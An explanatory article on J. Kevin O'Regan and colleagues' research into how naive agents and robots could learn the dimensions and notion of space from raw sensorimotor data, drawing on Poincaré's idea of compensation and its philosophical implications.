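# J. Kevin O'Regan's work on how agents and robots can learn space from sensorimotor data

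## The question and Poincaré's idea of compensation

J. Kevin O'Regan is an experimental psychologist in Paris who studies perception and consciousness. Since 2003 he and various colleagues have asked what an agent could learn about space if it started with only the signals from its sensors and the commands it sends to its motors. The agent might be an animal's brain or a robot's control program. Their answer builds on the French mathematician Henri Poincaré's idea that an agent can cancel some changes in its surroundings by moving its own body, and that the notion of space comes from the changes it can cancel.

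### A program connected to an unknown body

In *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues built a simulation that shows how little information such an agent has. Their program receives 300 numbers and sends out 300 numbers. It isn't told which inputs come from an eye and which from a whisker, just as a robot's program wouldn't be told which come from a camera pixel and which from a joint sensor.

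The body at the other end is the head of a simulated rat. It has 90 sensors: 40 light-sensitive cells in each of its two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers. A random mixture spreads their signals over the 300 inputs. Another random mixture turns the 300 outputs into 16 control signals. Six of these set the position and orientation of the head, and five control each eye, with three for its orientation and two for the opening of the pupil and eyelids. The rat is surrounded by nine small lights.

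An engineer watching the simulation from outside can see that the head moves in three dimensions. The program has no outside view, and it cannot find the number of dimensions by counting its inputs. The designers chose 300 inputs arbitrarily, and they could have mixed the signals into 3,000 without changing the rat or its surroundings. Even the number of unmixed signals, 90, reflects only how many sensors they put on the head. Poincaré had likewise argued that if each muscle gives rise to its own sensation, a space built from those sensations would have as many dimensions as the body has muscles.

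The values of the signals are no better a guide, because they depend on the sensor. Philipona and colleagues give the example of a light sensor of unknown make in a world with a single point of light. Its readings could be anything, but any such sensor will give equal readings at all places equally far from the light. The program can only hope to learn facts about space that, like this one, stay the same when the encoding changes.

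A *naive agent* is an agent in the program's position, with no knowledge at the start of its sensors, its motors, its body or space. The list of numbers it sends out is its motor state, M, and the list it receives is its sensory state, S. The environmental state, E, is the configuration of everything outside the agent, which it cannot read directly. A function φ, the *sensorimotor law*, ties the three together:

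S = φ(M, E)

The law φ covers both the body and the world, because the motor state M sets the body's configuration, and that configuration and the environment together determine the sensor readings S. The agent has no access to φ itself. It can only choose M, record S, and look for regularities in the results.

E is not the same as space. *Discovering space* (Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an environment in which the only change is an object switching between four colours. E then has four possible values, which do not differ spatially. For simplicity, the paper also assumes that sensors and motors respond instantly, and that proprioception (signals about the state of the agent's own body) adds nothing to what M already contains.

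### O'Regan's route to the problem

O'Regan studied theoretical physics in England and moved to Paris in 1975 to work in experimental psychology at the CNRS, the French national research organisation. His doctorate was on eye movements in reading. He then asked why the visual world looks stable although the eyes keep moving, and this led him to doubt the usual view that seeing means building a picture of the world inside the brain.

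In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë proposed instead that seeing is a way of exploring the world. It differs from hearing and touch in its *sensorimotor contingencies*, the regularities in how the perceiver's actions change the sensory input. When the eyes turn, the image on the retina shifts and distorts, but the sound at the ears stays the same. On this theory, to perceive is to exercise a practical mastery of such regularities. To exercise it is to be using it at the time. A missile guidance system, for example, may store routines for following many types of aircraft, but it exercises only the one for the aircraft it is following now. The perceiver does not have to be moving at every instant. O'Regan and Degenaar compare this to a dancer who pauses for a moment in a dance.

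The 2001 paper already describes the naive agent, though not by that name. O'Regan and Noë imagine engineers who steer an underwater vessel by remote control after a sea monster has mixed up the connections in the cable. The screens and dials no longer make sense, but the engineers should be able to work out which button does what by pressing buttons and watching what changes. The paper also gives an example of a spatial fact that holds however the inputs are scrambled. If an eye moves along a very long straight line, the same cells stay on the line, so the stimulation does not change. This would be true even for an eye with a crumpled retina and a tangled optic nerve.

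Space is a good test case for the theory because no sensor measures it directly. An object's position affects the signals from cameras and microphones, but none of those signals is the position itself. If O'Regan and Noë are right, space must therefore appear as a regularity in how signals change with movement. In *Learning abstract perceptual notions*, Terekhov and O'Regan (2019) add that a notion like space is a law about how information can change, which is more than a statistical pattern in the data.

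O'Regan does not think that learning these laws would be enough to make an agent feel anything. In *The Explanatory Status of the Sensorimotor Approach to Phenomenal Consciousness*, he holds that the laws fix the quality of an experience (the softness of a sponge lies in the way it gives when pressed), but that being conscious of the quality also requires higher-order access, in which the agent knows what it is attending to and that it could be attending to other things. A dishwashing robot that picked sponges for their softness would not yet have this access.

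### Poincaré's argument

Poincaré published the argument in 1895, in an article on space and geometry that later became a chapter of *Science and Hypothesis*. He starts from the claim that no sensation has spatial content on its own. He argues that the notion of space can come only from the laws by which sensations follow one another.

1. Some changes in sensation come about without any act of the agent. Others accompany its own voluntary movements. Poincaré calls the former external changes and the latter internal ones. The agent can sort them without knowing any geometry, since it has access to its own commands: if S changes while M stays the same, something outside has changed.
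2. After certain external changes, the agent can get its earlier sensations back by moving.
3. External changes that allow this are *displacements*. Those that do not are changes of state.
4. The agent's own movements divide in the same way. A movement that can correct an external change is a displacement too, and a movement that merely rearranges the parts of the body is not.

Suppose the environment changes from E to E′ while the agent stays in motor state M. The change is compensable if the agent can find a motor state M′ for which φ(M′, E′) = φ(M, E).

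Alexander Terekhov and O'Regan give an everyday example of compensation in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (2016). Someone stands in front of a red ball, and the ball moves one metre away. The input to the retina changes, but the observer can restore it by walking one metre in the same direction. If the ball had turned blue instead, no walk could have restored the input. The example works as long as the ball is all there is to see. If there were a wall behind it, the walk would restore the view of the ball but change the view of the wall. This is why Poincaré requires that whatever moves, and the sense organs too, should move as a solid body does.

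In his 1898 article *On the Foundations of Geometry*, Poincaré argues that an observer cannot tell a change of place from a change of colour by sensations alone. He gives the example of a sphere, half blue and half red, that turns in front of an observer so that blue gives way to red. He compares it with a blue liquid in a vase that turns red through a chemical reaction. The observer's impression changes in the same way both times, but only with the sphere can the observer recover the blue, by walking round to the other side. A being unable to move could therefore never draw the distinction, however rich its sensations and however much the objects around it moved.

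The criterion also links changes whose sensations have nothing in common. A second sphere, half green and half yellow, makes the same turn. The change from green to yellow does not resemble the change from blue to red, but the same walk corrects both, and this is Poincaré's only reason for calling them the same displacement. Nabonnand points out a slip here in *La théorie de l'espace de Poincaré*. One walk may correct changes a and b, and another may correct b and c, even though no single walk corrects both a and c. The repair is to count two changes as the same displacement whenever a chain of such links joins them.

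This test has two limitations for anyone who wants to build such an agent. First, a match can occur by chance. This will happen often with a single light sensor, and only with many sensors does a chance return of the whole earlier input become unlikely. Second, the test depends on what the agent can do. Laflaquière and colleagues note that an agent with the usual movements of animals and robots cannot compensate for a change of colour, but an agent with other abilities might. For example, if every lamp in a room grew brighter by the same factor, an agent could cancel the change by narrowing its pupil, even though nothing had moved.

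### Why displacements form a group

In mathematics, a *group* is a set of transformations in which any two combine into another member of the set and each can be undone. It seems that displacements must form a group. Suppose the ball moves a metre away and then a metre to the left. The observer can cancel each move with a walk, so the two walks together should cancel the combined move, which would make it a displacement too. The ball can also undo a move by returning the way it came, and the observer can cancel that return by following it back.

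Poincaré saw that this does not quite prove the point. Call the moves A and B and the walks that cancel them A′ and B′. The observer knows that A followed by A′ restores the original sensations, as does B followed by B′. But in the sequence A, B, B′, A′, the observer makes the walk B′ before A has been cancelled, and logic alone does not guarantee that B′ will still cancel B. In experience it seems to, but only roughly, because no compensation is ever exact. Poincaré concluded that the mind has the idea of a group in advance and applies it because experience fits it closely enough.

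Philipona and colleagues close this gap by the way they define their terms. They look for reversible transformations that come in pairs, g₁ acting on the motor state and g₂ on the environmental state, such that

φ(g₁(M), g₂(E)) = φ(M, E) for every M and every E.

If two such pairs each leave the sensory state unchanged from any starting point, then carrying out one after the other also leaves it unchanged, so the pairs form a group. The difficulty now lies in the requirement that each pair work from every starting point. A given body and world may not contain any such pairs, and the agent has to discover whether they do.

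The group matters because its dimension does not depend on the sensors. In ordinary space a solid body can slide in three independent directions and turn about three independent axes, so the group of rigid displacements has dimension six, whether the agent is a rat with 90 sensors or a robot with a million. O'Regan's early papers with Philipona describe a program that finds this number.

### From Nicod to the Paris groups

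The philosopher Jean Nicod extended Poincaré's approach in the 1920s and showed that the order of sensations in time can reveal the topology of space, or which places adjoin which. This line of research then lapsed for decades, until Benjamin Kuipers and others revived it in artificial intelligence and robotics, starting in 1978.

O'Regan began this work with David Philipona, of Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris, and Jean-Pierre Nadal, of the statistical physics laboratory at the École normale supérieure. In *Is There Something Out There?* (2003), they simulated an organism that could work out the dimension of its group of rigid displacements, even though its connections to its sensors and motors were arbitrary. The paper on the rat followed, with Olivier Coenen of Sony as a fourth author.

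From 2010 Alban Laflaquière, Bruno Gas and Sylvain Argentieri, at a robotics institute of the Université Pierre et Marie Curie, took up Philipona's simulation. They gave it a more lifelike sense of hearing and then, as Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2018), in *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent*, report, tried to extend it from minute movements to ones a robot might really make. (Some papers from these years went online only in 2018, so their dates can mislead.)

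By 2013 Terekhov and O'Regan were working together at the Université Paris Descartes, funded by O'Regan's European project FEEL. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, FEEL aimed to give the idea of a sensorimotor contingency a mathematical basis and to test the theory in several fields, including developmental robotics, which studies robots that learn their abilities by exploring. The two groups also published together. Laflaquière, O'Regan, Argentieri, Gas and Terekhov co-wrote *Learning agent's spatial configuration* (2018), and by the time of *Discovering space* Laflaquière had moved to SoftBank Robotics' AI laboratory.

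## How an agent can count the dimensions of space

In *Is There Something Out There?*, Philipona and colleagues turn Poincaré's idea of compensation into an algorithm. They suggest that a brain arrives at notions such as body, environment, space and object by trying to explain the link between its outputs and inputs with a few parameters. Their algorithm tests part of this suggestion by finding the dimension of a simulated organism's group of rigid displacements.

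### Three counts and a subtraction

The agent starts in a motor state M₀ and an environmental state E₀, and studies only small changes around that point. For small changes the sensorimotor law φ is almost linear: doubling a movement doubles its effect on the sensors, and the effects of two movements add up. A small change in the sensory state therefore has two parts, one from the agent and one from the environment:

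dS = (∂φ/∂M) dM + (∂φ/∂E) dE

The agent then counts the independent ways in which its sensory state can vary under three conditions:

- m is the count when the agent moves and the environment stays still.
- e is the count when the agent stays still and the environment changes.
- b is the count when both change.

If the agent and the environment affected the sensors in entirely different ways, b would equal m + e. If b is smaller than that, there are some sensory changes that either side could have produced, and adding m to e counts them twice. The number of independent changes of this kind is

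d = m + e − b

These are the compensable changes. If the environment moves the sensory state in a direction the agent can also move it, the agent can move it back.

Suppose, for example, that the agent is a carriage on a rail with two light sensors. The only other thing in its world is a lamp that can slide along a parallel rail and change brightness. The carriage can only slide, so m = 1. The lamp can slide or change brightness, so e = 2. When both the carriage and the lamp vary, b is still 2, because sliding the carriage left changes the readings in the same way as sliding the lamp right. So d = 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, which is correct for a world where things can only move along a line.

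To find each count, the agent makes many small movements (or waits through many small changes outside) and stores the resulting sensory changes as the columns of a matrix. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, then finds the direction in which these changes spread out most, the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. The singular values measure the spread in each direction. If 300 sensory inputs can vary together in only nine independent ways, nine singular values are large and the rest would ideally be zero. In practice the rest are small but not zero, so the program finds the largest ratio between one singular value and the next, and counts the values before that drop.

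Re-encoding the signals does not change the result. Suppose we replace every sensory state S with h(S), where h is any smooth function with a smooth inverse. Close to the starting point, h can stretch and tilt the directions in which S varies, but it cannot merge two independent directions or split one into two. The counts m, e and b therefore stay the same, and so does d.

In *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues prove a more general result about the reversible transformations of the motor and environmental states that leave the sensory state unchanged. Two sensorimotor laws share the same set of these transformations if and only if one law is a re-encoding of the other. The changes that the agent cannot sense therefore contain everything about the law that does not depend on the encoding.

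### The simulated rat

In the first stage of the rat simulation, the nine lights stay still while the program sends out varying commands. The head and eyes have 16 controls, but the program finds only 14 independent sensory variations. This is because narrowing the pupil and lowering the eyelids have the same effect on the sensors, reducing the total light that reaches the retina, so these two controls count as one in each eye.

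In the second stage the program holds its commands constant while the lights move. Each of the nine lights can move in three directions, and the program finds 27 variations. It does not need a third stage in which everything moves, because it can combine these with the 14 from the first stage. It finds that only 35 of the 41 are independent, so d = 14 + 27 − 35 = 6.

In a space of n dimensions, a solid body can slide in n independent directions and turn in n(n−1)/2 independent ways, one for each pair of directions. The total number of independent movements is therefore n(n+1)/2, which is 1 for a line, 3 for a plane, 6 for ordinary three-dimensional space and 10 for a space of four dimensions.

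The program also finds the motor commands that make the six movements. In each of the six overlaps between the two sets of directions, a mixture of changes due to the head equals a mixture of changes due to the lights. The program works backwards from this match to a motor command, which Philipona and colleagues call a "measuring rod". These six commands move the head as a rigid whole, whereas random commands also turn the eyes in different directions and open and close the eyelids.

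In Poincaré's account, an observer watches an object move and then cancels the change by walking. The rat's program does not need an example of this, and the nine lights do not need to move together like parts of a solid body. Because the effects of small movements add together, the program can calculate that some combination of the lights' separate movements would have the same effect as a movement of the head.

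However, a match at one starting point might be an accident of where the lights are. The theorem that links these commands to the group requires the match to hold wherever the lights are. The simulation computed the overlap around a single starting point, so it confirms that the count is correct but does not carry out the full mathematical method, which also follows each movement across many states of the environment.

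### What a count of three leaves open

The step from d to the dimension of space assumes that the agent can make every rigid displacement. Laflaquière and colleagues simulated an agent that cannot, because its head turns about three axes but the centre of the head stays fixed. Each of its two eyes also turns about three axes and has 20 light-sensitive cells. The environment consists of three lights that move on a sphere one metre in radius around the head.

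The head and eyes give m = 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. Each light can move in two directions on the sphere, so e = 6. When everything moves, b = 12, so d = 9 + 6 − 12 = 3. This is the correct dimension for the group, because the agent can compensate only for rotations of the lights about the centre of its head. If the head and the lights could also shift position, d would be 6.

But an agent that took its three compensable changes to be all the rigid displacements of its space would conclude that it lived in a plane, because a body on a flat surface also has three, two for sliding and one for turning. An agent in ordinary space that can slide in all three directions but cannot turn has three as well. The group has the same dimension in all three cases, so the agent cannot tell them apart by counting.

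It could choose by testing whether the order of its movements matters. Suppose the agent makes a small movement A, then a small movement B, then undoes A, then undoes B. If the order of A and B makes no difference, the agent ends up where it started. If the order does matter, a small movement is left over, which mathematicians describe with the *Lie bracket* of A and B.

The three cases give different brackets:

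| Movements the agent can make | d | What is left over |
|---|---|---|
| Slides in ordinary space | 3 | Nothing, for any pair of slides |
| Slides and turns in a plane | 3 | Nothing for two slides; a slide for a turn and a slide |
| Turns about a fixed point in ordinary space | 3 | A turn about a third axis, for turns about two axes at right angles |

A count of six is ambiguous in the same way. A curved three-dimensional space can also have a six-dimensional group of rigid displacements if its curvature is the same everywhere, and so can the rotations about a fixed point in four-dimensional space form a six-dimensional group. The rat's result is consistent with ordinary flat space, but it does not show that the space is flat. The brackets would show this, because the bracket of two translations is zero in flat space and a small rotation in curved space.

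Philipona and colleagues show that an agent could find the brackets from its sensory input alone. The agent would return to the same motor state many times, with the environment in a different state each time. It would then make the same small movement and record the direction in which its sensory state changes. This gives an arrow at every sensory state it has visited. A second movement gives a second set of arrows, and the bracket of the two sets corresponds to the bracket of the two movements.

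They had not yet built this into the rat's program when they wrote the paper, though they mention first successful experiments on estimating the bracket. Each of the rat's six movements is an arbitrary mixture of slides and turns, and the bracket could let the program separate slides from turns, and turns about one centre from turns about another. The measurement is delicate because what is left over is much smaller than the movements that produce it. For example, two turns of a hundredth of a radian about axes at right angles leave a turn of about a ten-thousandth of a radian.

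Estimating such structure from data is still a research problem in machine learning. *Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery* (2026) presents a learned method that uses a finite set of samples of a function to estimate which small transformations leave the function unchanged and how many of these are independent.

### What the body and the surroundings must allow

The mathematics requires sensors that can register every change in the environment while the agent holds still. The rat easily meets this condition, with 90 signals for 27 possible changes. If it had only 20 signals, the lights could produce every possible sensory change, and e and b would both be 20. The program would then get d = 14 + 20 − 20 = 14 and would treat even an eyelid movement as a displacement. An agent with poor sensors overestimates the dimension because it mistakes different situations for the same one.

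If the environment is too simple, the program makes the opposite error and counts too few dimensions. With a single light in place of the nine, e would be 3, and d can never exceed e. Rotating the world around that light would not change what the rat senses, so the program could not count those rotations.

The agent also has to leave out proprioceptive signals. The Neurorobotics Project's *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, a later reimplementation of the 2003 procedure, does this first by holding the motor command constant while the environment changes and discarding every input that stays the same. If the agent kept the signals from its joints, no movement could restore the whole sensory state. After walking up to the ball again, it would receive the earlier image from its eyes but different signals from its legs, because its posture would have changed.

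The method also requires times when only the agent or only the environment moves. The agent can keep itself still but not its environment, and while moving it cannot directly tell whether something outside has moved too. It could return to its starting posture and check that the sensory state is the same as before, though this would miss anything that moved and came back. In the simulations, the designers kept the lights in place during the first stage.

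Even under these conditions, the method would count a change of brightness that the agent can cancel with its pupils. The rat's lights never change in brightness. If all nine could also brighten and dim together, e would rise to 28 while b stayed at 35, since the pupils can already produce the same effect. The program would then count seven. The Neurorobotics Project's *Source code for sensorimotor_dependencies.organisms* includes an organism with this ability, and according to its documentation, control of the pupil should add a dimension. No number of spatial dimensions n gives n(n+1)/2 = 7, so the agent might suspect an error, but it would need a further test to find which of the seven was not spatial.

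A less obvious assumption is that the motor state fixes where the agent is. According to Godon, Argentieri and Gas (2020), in *A Formal Account of Structuring Motor Actions With Sensory Prediction*, the earlier formalism applies only to agents with a fixed base, such as an arm bolted to a table. For these agents, one motor state in one environment always gives the same sensory state. But a robot that crawls along a coloured wall can have the same joint angles in two places and see a different colour in each, so the equation S = φ(M, E) fails if M means the joint angles and E the state of the wall. The rat avoids this problem because its commands set the position of its head directly. Godon and colleagues deal with the problem by describing the agent's actions as changes of position and posture instead of motor states.

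### From minute movements to larger ones

The procedure relies on φ being nearly linear, which is true only for very small movements. When an agent turns its head about one axis, its sensory state traces a curve through the space of possible inputs. A short piece of the curve is almost straight, but a longer piece bends across two or more directions, so a method that counts straight directions gives too many dimensions.

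Philipona and colleagues had already met a related difficulty: they say their first method of estimating the agent's own variations needed unrealistic accuracy. For the rat they used rates of change instead, because at any instant the rate at which the sensory state changes depends linearly on the rate at which the motor command changes, however curved φ is. The program also adjusts its movements as it goes, until each one mainly drives a single combination of inputs, which makes the singular values easier to read.

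In *Space dimension perception from the multimodal sensorimotor flow*, Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2010) first confirmed the count in simulation, with hearing alone and then with vision added. They also ran a preliminary hardware test with a dummy head on a mechanical neck. Microphones in its two realistic ears recorded white noise from a fixed source. Tilting the head should have given one dimension, rolling it one, and doing both two, but their poster reports estimates of two, one and three, respectively.

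They attribute the errors to the fairly large movements and find it somewhat reassuring that the first two estimates add up to the third. This is weak support, since two of the three estimates were wrong. The noise source also never moved, so the test measured only m and did not show that a physical robot could find its compensable changes.

In the later study of the simulated head with three lights, Laflaquière and colleagues measured how quickly the linear method fails as movements grow. They set the largest movement at values from a millionth of a degree to ten degrees. At each value they ran 100 trials, with 1,000 movements for each of the three counts. The method worked well at a millionth of a degree and got steadily worse at larger values. For a light on the one-metre sphere, a millionth of a degree is about 17 nanometres, far too small for a robot to make or sense reliably.

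Their first remedy was curvilinear component analysis, a method that can flatten curved data. It tries to lay the data out in one dimension, then two, and so on up to 15, while keeping neighbouring points the same distance apart. With too few dimensions it has to distort the distances, so the error should drop sharply once there are enough. By itself, the method never got m or b right, and it found e in only about 40% of trials.

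These results were just as poor for tiny movements as for large ones, which suggested that curvature was not the cause. The researchers suspected the shape of the data instead. Some movements affected the sensors much more than others, so the points formed a long, thin cloud, and the method treated the thin directions as noise. Stretching the cloud in those directions afterwards would also have magnified any real noise there.

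Laflaquière and colleagues instead changed how the program explores. After each batch of movements, it finds the directions in which the sensory state varied least, then makes larger movements of the kind that produced variation in those directions. It does this ten times without raising the overall limit on the size of movement. With this change, the results stayed satisfactory for movements up to about a tenth of a degree, and up to one degree for e. A tenth of a degree moves a light on the sphere by nearly two millimetres, which they consider a reasonable size of movement for a robot.

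Two features of the method make it less useful to a naive agent than it appears from these figures. First, it performed best when the program adapted its exploration using movements of a millionth of a degree and then scaled them up, so it still needed the minute movements it was meant to replace. Adapting directly at the larger sizes worked up to about a tenth of a degree, but beyond that it failed sooner than scaling up did. Second, to estimate e and b, the program adapted the movements of the lights as well as those of the head. This is possible in a simulation, but an agent in a real room can't control how the things around it move.

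Very small movements do not guarantee a correct count either. The Neurorobotics Project's code includes a documented sample run for an organism with two eyes, which move and turn independently, and three lights of fixed brightness. The correct counts are 12 for the eyes, 9 for the lights and 15 for both together, which gives 12 + 9 − 15 = 6. The run used random changes with a spread of a hundred-millionth of a unit and returned 10, 5 and 11, which gives 4. The program had missed some of the directions in which the input varied, and it could not have detected this from its own data.

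## Displacements, and whether space must exist to be learned

An agent that has counted six independent displacements cannot tell from that count whether two particular changes, such as the turns of Poincaré's two spheres, were the same displacement. In *Space as an invention of biological organisms*, Terekhov and O'Regan (2013) propose a way for a naive agent to recognise when two changes are the same displacement. They then argue that an agent could learn such displacements even if there were no physical space. *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* is the later journal version of this work.

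### Matching functions

Their simplest agent is a tray containing one light sensor. A muscle slides the sensor along the tray, and a proprioceptive signal p varies with the muscle's length. The agent scans its surroundings by sliding the sensor from one end to the other and recording the light reading at each value of p. As long as nothing outside moves, this record predicts every reading, and the agent does not need a notion of space.

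Now all the lights shift together by a small distance. The old record fails, so the agent scans again. The sensor can still reach some of the places, relative to the lights, that it reached before, but it reaches them at different values of p. The light reading at each of these places is the same as before. The agent pairs each old value of p with the new value that gives the same reading, and the pairs make up a *matching function*, p′ = f(p). (Terekhov and O'Regan write it as φ, but it is not the sensorimotor law φ.)

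Suppose p is the square of the sensor's distance in centimetres from the left end of the tray, though the agent does not know this. Positions of 1, 2, 3 and 4 cm give p = 1, 4, 9 and 16. If the lights shift 1 cm to the right, the sensor gets the reading at 2 cm that it used to get at 1 cm, and so on along the tray. The matching function takes 1 to 4, 4 to 9 and 9 to 16, whatever the arrangement of lights. A shift of 2 cm gives a different function, which takes 1 to 9 and 4 to 16, and applying the first function twice has the same effect.

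The general reason is short. Let x be the position of the sensor, π(x) the proprioceptive signal at that position and σ(x) the light reading there. When the lights undergo a displacement D, the reading that the sensor used to get at x is now at D(x). The agent therefore pairs π(x) with π(D(x)), which means that

f = π ∘ D ∘ π⁻¹

The matching function converts the signal back to a position, displaces that position and converts the result to a signal. The light readings σ do not appear in the formula. The matching function depends on the displacement and the agent's body, but not on what moved. If the agent's body jumps and the lights stay still, the same reasoning applies, with D as the displacement of the lights relative to the body.

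The derivation needs a proprioceptive signal that determines the sensor's position. An agent that moved its body on legs, such as the crawling robot that Godon and colleagues describe, would lack this signal. The derivation also needs the sensor reading to differ at every position, but with only one light sensor, different positions often give the same reading by chance.

For this reason Terekhov and O'Regan gave the simulated agent two light sensors, a fixed distance apart, in *Learning abstract perceptual notions*, a 2014 conference paper that went online in 2019. The agent faced five lights at random positions and learned from 191 displacements, none longer than 95% of the sensors' track. It then used the matching functions to rescale its proprioceptive signal. The new distance between two values of p is the largest change that the function taking one to the other makes to any value of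 p. In the example above, the steps from 1 to 4 and from 9 to 16 look unequal, but the same function makes both, so they get the same new distance. In the simulation the rescaled signal closely followed the sensors' real position, which the agent had no access to.

### What a two-dimensional agent could recognise

In the larger simulation, a small retina with nine photoreceptors slides in two directions within a square tray. Eight proprioceptors, spread unevenly over the body, give a distorted measure of the retina's position. During learning, 200 lights shine from above. The agent scans them, jumps to another place, scans again and pairs the proprioceptive states at which all nine light readings agree. The jumps end on a grid of 91 by 91 points, and the agent learns a matching function for each, 8,281 in all.

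Terekhov and O'Regan then tested whether these functions work as a notion of displacement should. In one test, a circle of 40 lights moved, and then a circle, square, triangle or star moved. The agent compared the functions corresponding to the two moves. It identified equal displacements whatever the shape and wherever it started, even though the light readings changed in quite different ways.

In another test, the circle could stretch or shrink along one axis by up to 50% while the agent jumped, and the agent had to report whether the circle had changed. It looked for a matching function that would account for all the new readings, and reported a change if none fitted well enough. This is harder than comparing the views before and after the jump. In one example, the view of a stretched circle was closer to the original than the view of an unchanged circle after a jump. The agent still distinguished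 changed circles from unchanged ones, however long its jump. Terekhov and O'Regan take this as the beginning of a notion of space as an unchanging medium through which the agent moves.

The last test was about relative position. The agent went straight to a destination, returned to the start and then travelled by a route of two, three or four segments. The lights changed for every route, so it could not recognise the view on arrival. It applied the matching functions for the segments one after another and compared the result with the function for the direct route. It usually recognised when the two routes ended in the same place, but was less reliable with more segments because small errors added up.

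These results depend on a tolerance the designers chose. For displacements, they set it so that the agent would accept 90% of those that differed by less than 0.005, where the retina's range of movement is one unit wide. The matching functions also do not quite form a group, because each covers only the places the agent can reach both before and after the shift. Applying two in a row can therefore cover fewer places than the single function for the whole displacement.

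The agent learned only from rigid displacements, but pilot simulations suggest that it didn't need this restriction. In these simulations, Terekhov and O'Regan let the environment shift and then deform along one axis. The resulting functions had less than 3% of the matches that a rigid displacement gives, and they varied with the arrangement of lights. An agent could therefore discard any function with too few matches and end up with much the same collection. However, the designers programmed the agent to search for matches. Terekhov and O'Regan call their algorithm ad hoc and leave open how an agent would come to look for matches by itself. They suggest that a drive to describe its signals compactly might lead it to do so, since one function covers the same displacement in every environment.

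### How the body affects what counts as space

The simulated agent can slide its retina but not turn it, so its notion of space includes position but not orientation. If the lights rotated, sliding the retina would not restore the earlier readings across the whole scan, and the agent would treat the rotation as it treats a change of shape or colour.

An agent with more abilities than ours would make the opposite mistake. Suppose it could stretch its retina as well as slide and turn it. If it could also stretch its whole body, or if the things around it often stretched, it would find matching functions for stretching and count stretching as a displacement. Terekhov and O'Regan reason out both cases from the formula, extending x to include orientation or the amount of stretch, and do not report simulating either.

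The surroundings also affect what an agent learns, as they did for the simulated rat. Terekhov and O'Regan cite a 1970 experiment by Blakemore and Cooper, in which kittens raised among vertical stripes were blind to the displacement of horizontal objects. The experiment fits their account, but it does not show that kittens learn anything like matching functions.

### An agent that lives among sounds

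Terekhov and O'Regan's most unusual agent, inspired by Nicod, cannot move from its place. It has one hair cell, which vibrates in response to sound, and its world is a continuous note or chord. The cell vibrates most strongly when a note matches its natural frequency, which the agent can change by stiffening or loosening the cell at its base. The agent receives one signal for the strength of the vibration and another for the stiffness.

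This agent scans by tuning the cell from low to high. When the note changes, the peak in its record moves, and the agent pairs the stiffness values that give the same vibration before and after. If a chord moves up an octave, every frequency doubles, and the cell responds at 440 hertz as it did at 220. The same matching function works for any note or chord that moves up an octave, so the agent comes to treat the transposition of a chord as a displacement. For this agent, the unchanging medium is the musical scale, and the relative position of two chords is the interval between them. Terekhov and O'Regan compare a piece of music heard by this agent to a silent film in which objects appear, move around and vanish.

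They call the audio agent's spatial notions "incorrect" because they correspond to pitch and not to physical space. *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* uses "space" more broadly. It argues that even simple observers can form the notion of a space from what is common to the actions that cancel sensory changes, and it applies this idea to patterns of gene activity and to the forms a body can take. For example, it describes flatworms exposed to barium as searching a space of gene activity for changes that keep their physiology normal. In this broader sense, pitch is a space for the audio agent, so its notions are not mistaken.

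### The argument that space is an invention

Terekhov and O'Regan's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A naive agent has only its signals to go on, so its notion of space must come from regularities in them.
2. Matching functions are enough for a basic notion of space. With them an agent can recognise a displacement whatever moves, separate it from a deformation and recognise a relative position whatever the route.
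3. An agent can learn matching functions if its readings depend on some variable x that it can change and that its proprioception fixes. There must also be changes, frequent enough to learn from, that transform x in the same way in every environment and form a group.
4. The variable x does not have to be a position in physical space. For the audio agent it is frequency.
5. An agent can therefore acquire a notion of space without a physical space for that notion to represent.

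The modest conclusion is that the notion of space requires only certain regularities. The mathematics supports this, since the formula for f holds whatever x stands for. The easiest premise to dispute is that matching functions amount to a notion of space. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Space as an Interventional Invariant*, count a relation as spatial only if, among other things, it appears across several senses, as when a turn of the head changes what both the eyes and the ears receive. The audio agent has only one external sense and would fail this test, but so would the agent with the retina. A designer could also give the audio agent a patch of skin that felt the same vibrations. The objection can therefore be met by adding senses to the agent, without assuming that physical space exists.

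Terekhov and O'Regan go much further and suggest that "there may in fact be no physical space", and that our impression of it may be a gross oversimplification produced by our perceptual systems. Alternatively, they suggest, space may have more than three dimensions, most of which we perceive as non-spatial properties because we cannot make the movements that would compensate for changes in them.

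If we would have a notion of space whether or not space existed, then having the notion is poor evidence that space exists, but this does not establish the stronger suggestion. The audio agent's notion depends on frequency, which is a real physical variable, and the transpositions it detects are real changes in the sound. The agent is wrong only if it takes pitch to be physical space. Its case shows that something other than physical space can produce the regularities, but not that they need no source. Nor does one mistaken agent show that we are mistaken. We can identify its error because we know about sound waves and hair cells, and we have no comparable account of what would produce our own regularities if space did not exist.

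In the 2013 paper, Terekhov and O'Regan themselves attribute the simulated tray's success to space, writing that the same function links scans of different environments "because of the existence of space". *Discovering space*, which they later wrote with Laflaquière and colleagues, also describes space as inducing the regularities that an agent finds. These statements do not contradict the modest conclusion, but they leave space as the ordinary explanation of why one function works for every environment, and anyone who wants to do without space needs another explanation.

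It is also unclear what it would mean for there to be no space. In *Spacetime isn't real in the way you think*, the philosopher of physics Knox rejects the idea that spacetime is a container and understands it as whatever plays the right roles in our best physical theories. If that is correct, discovering that something unfamiliar underlies our regularities would not show that space is absent. We might only have learned what space is. Frequency would still not count as space, because it plays that role for the audio agent but not in physics.

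The suggestion about extra dimensions has a similar gap. Which changes an agent treats as spatial depends on which ones it can cancel, and these may include stretching or, as with the pupil, a change of brightness. We can learn about the agent's abilities from this, but physicists would still need other evidence to decide how many dimensions space has.

### Lenay and Steiner on taking space as given

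In *Beyond the internalism/externalism debate*, Lenay and Steiner also object to starting from space, but they do not conclude that it may be unreal. They criticize both sides of the dispute over whether perception happens wholly inside the head or extends into the body and its surroundings. They argue that both sides assume a space in which the perceiver is here and the object is there, when a theory of perception should explain how a perceiver comes to have such a space.

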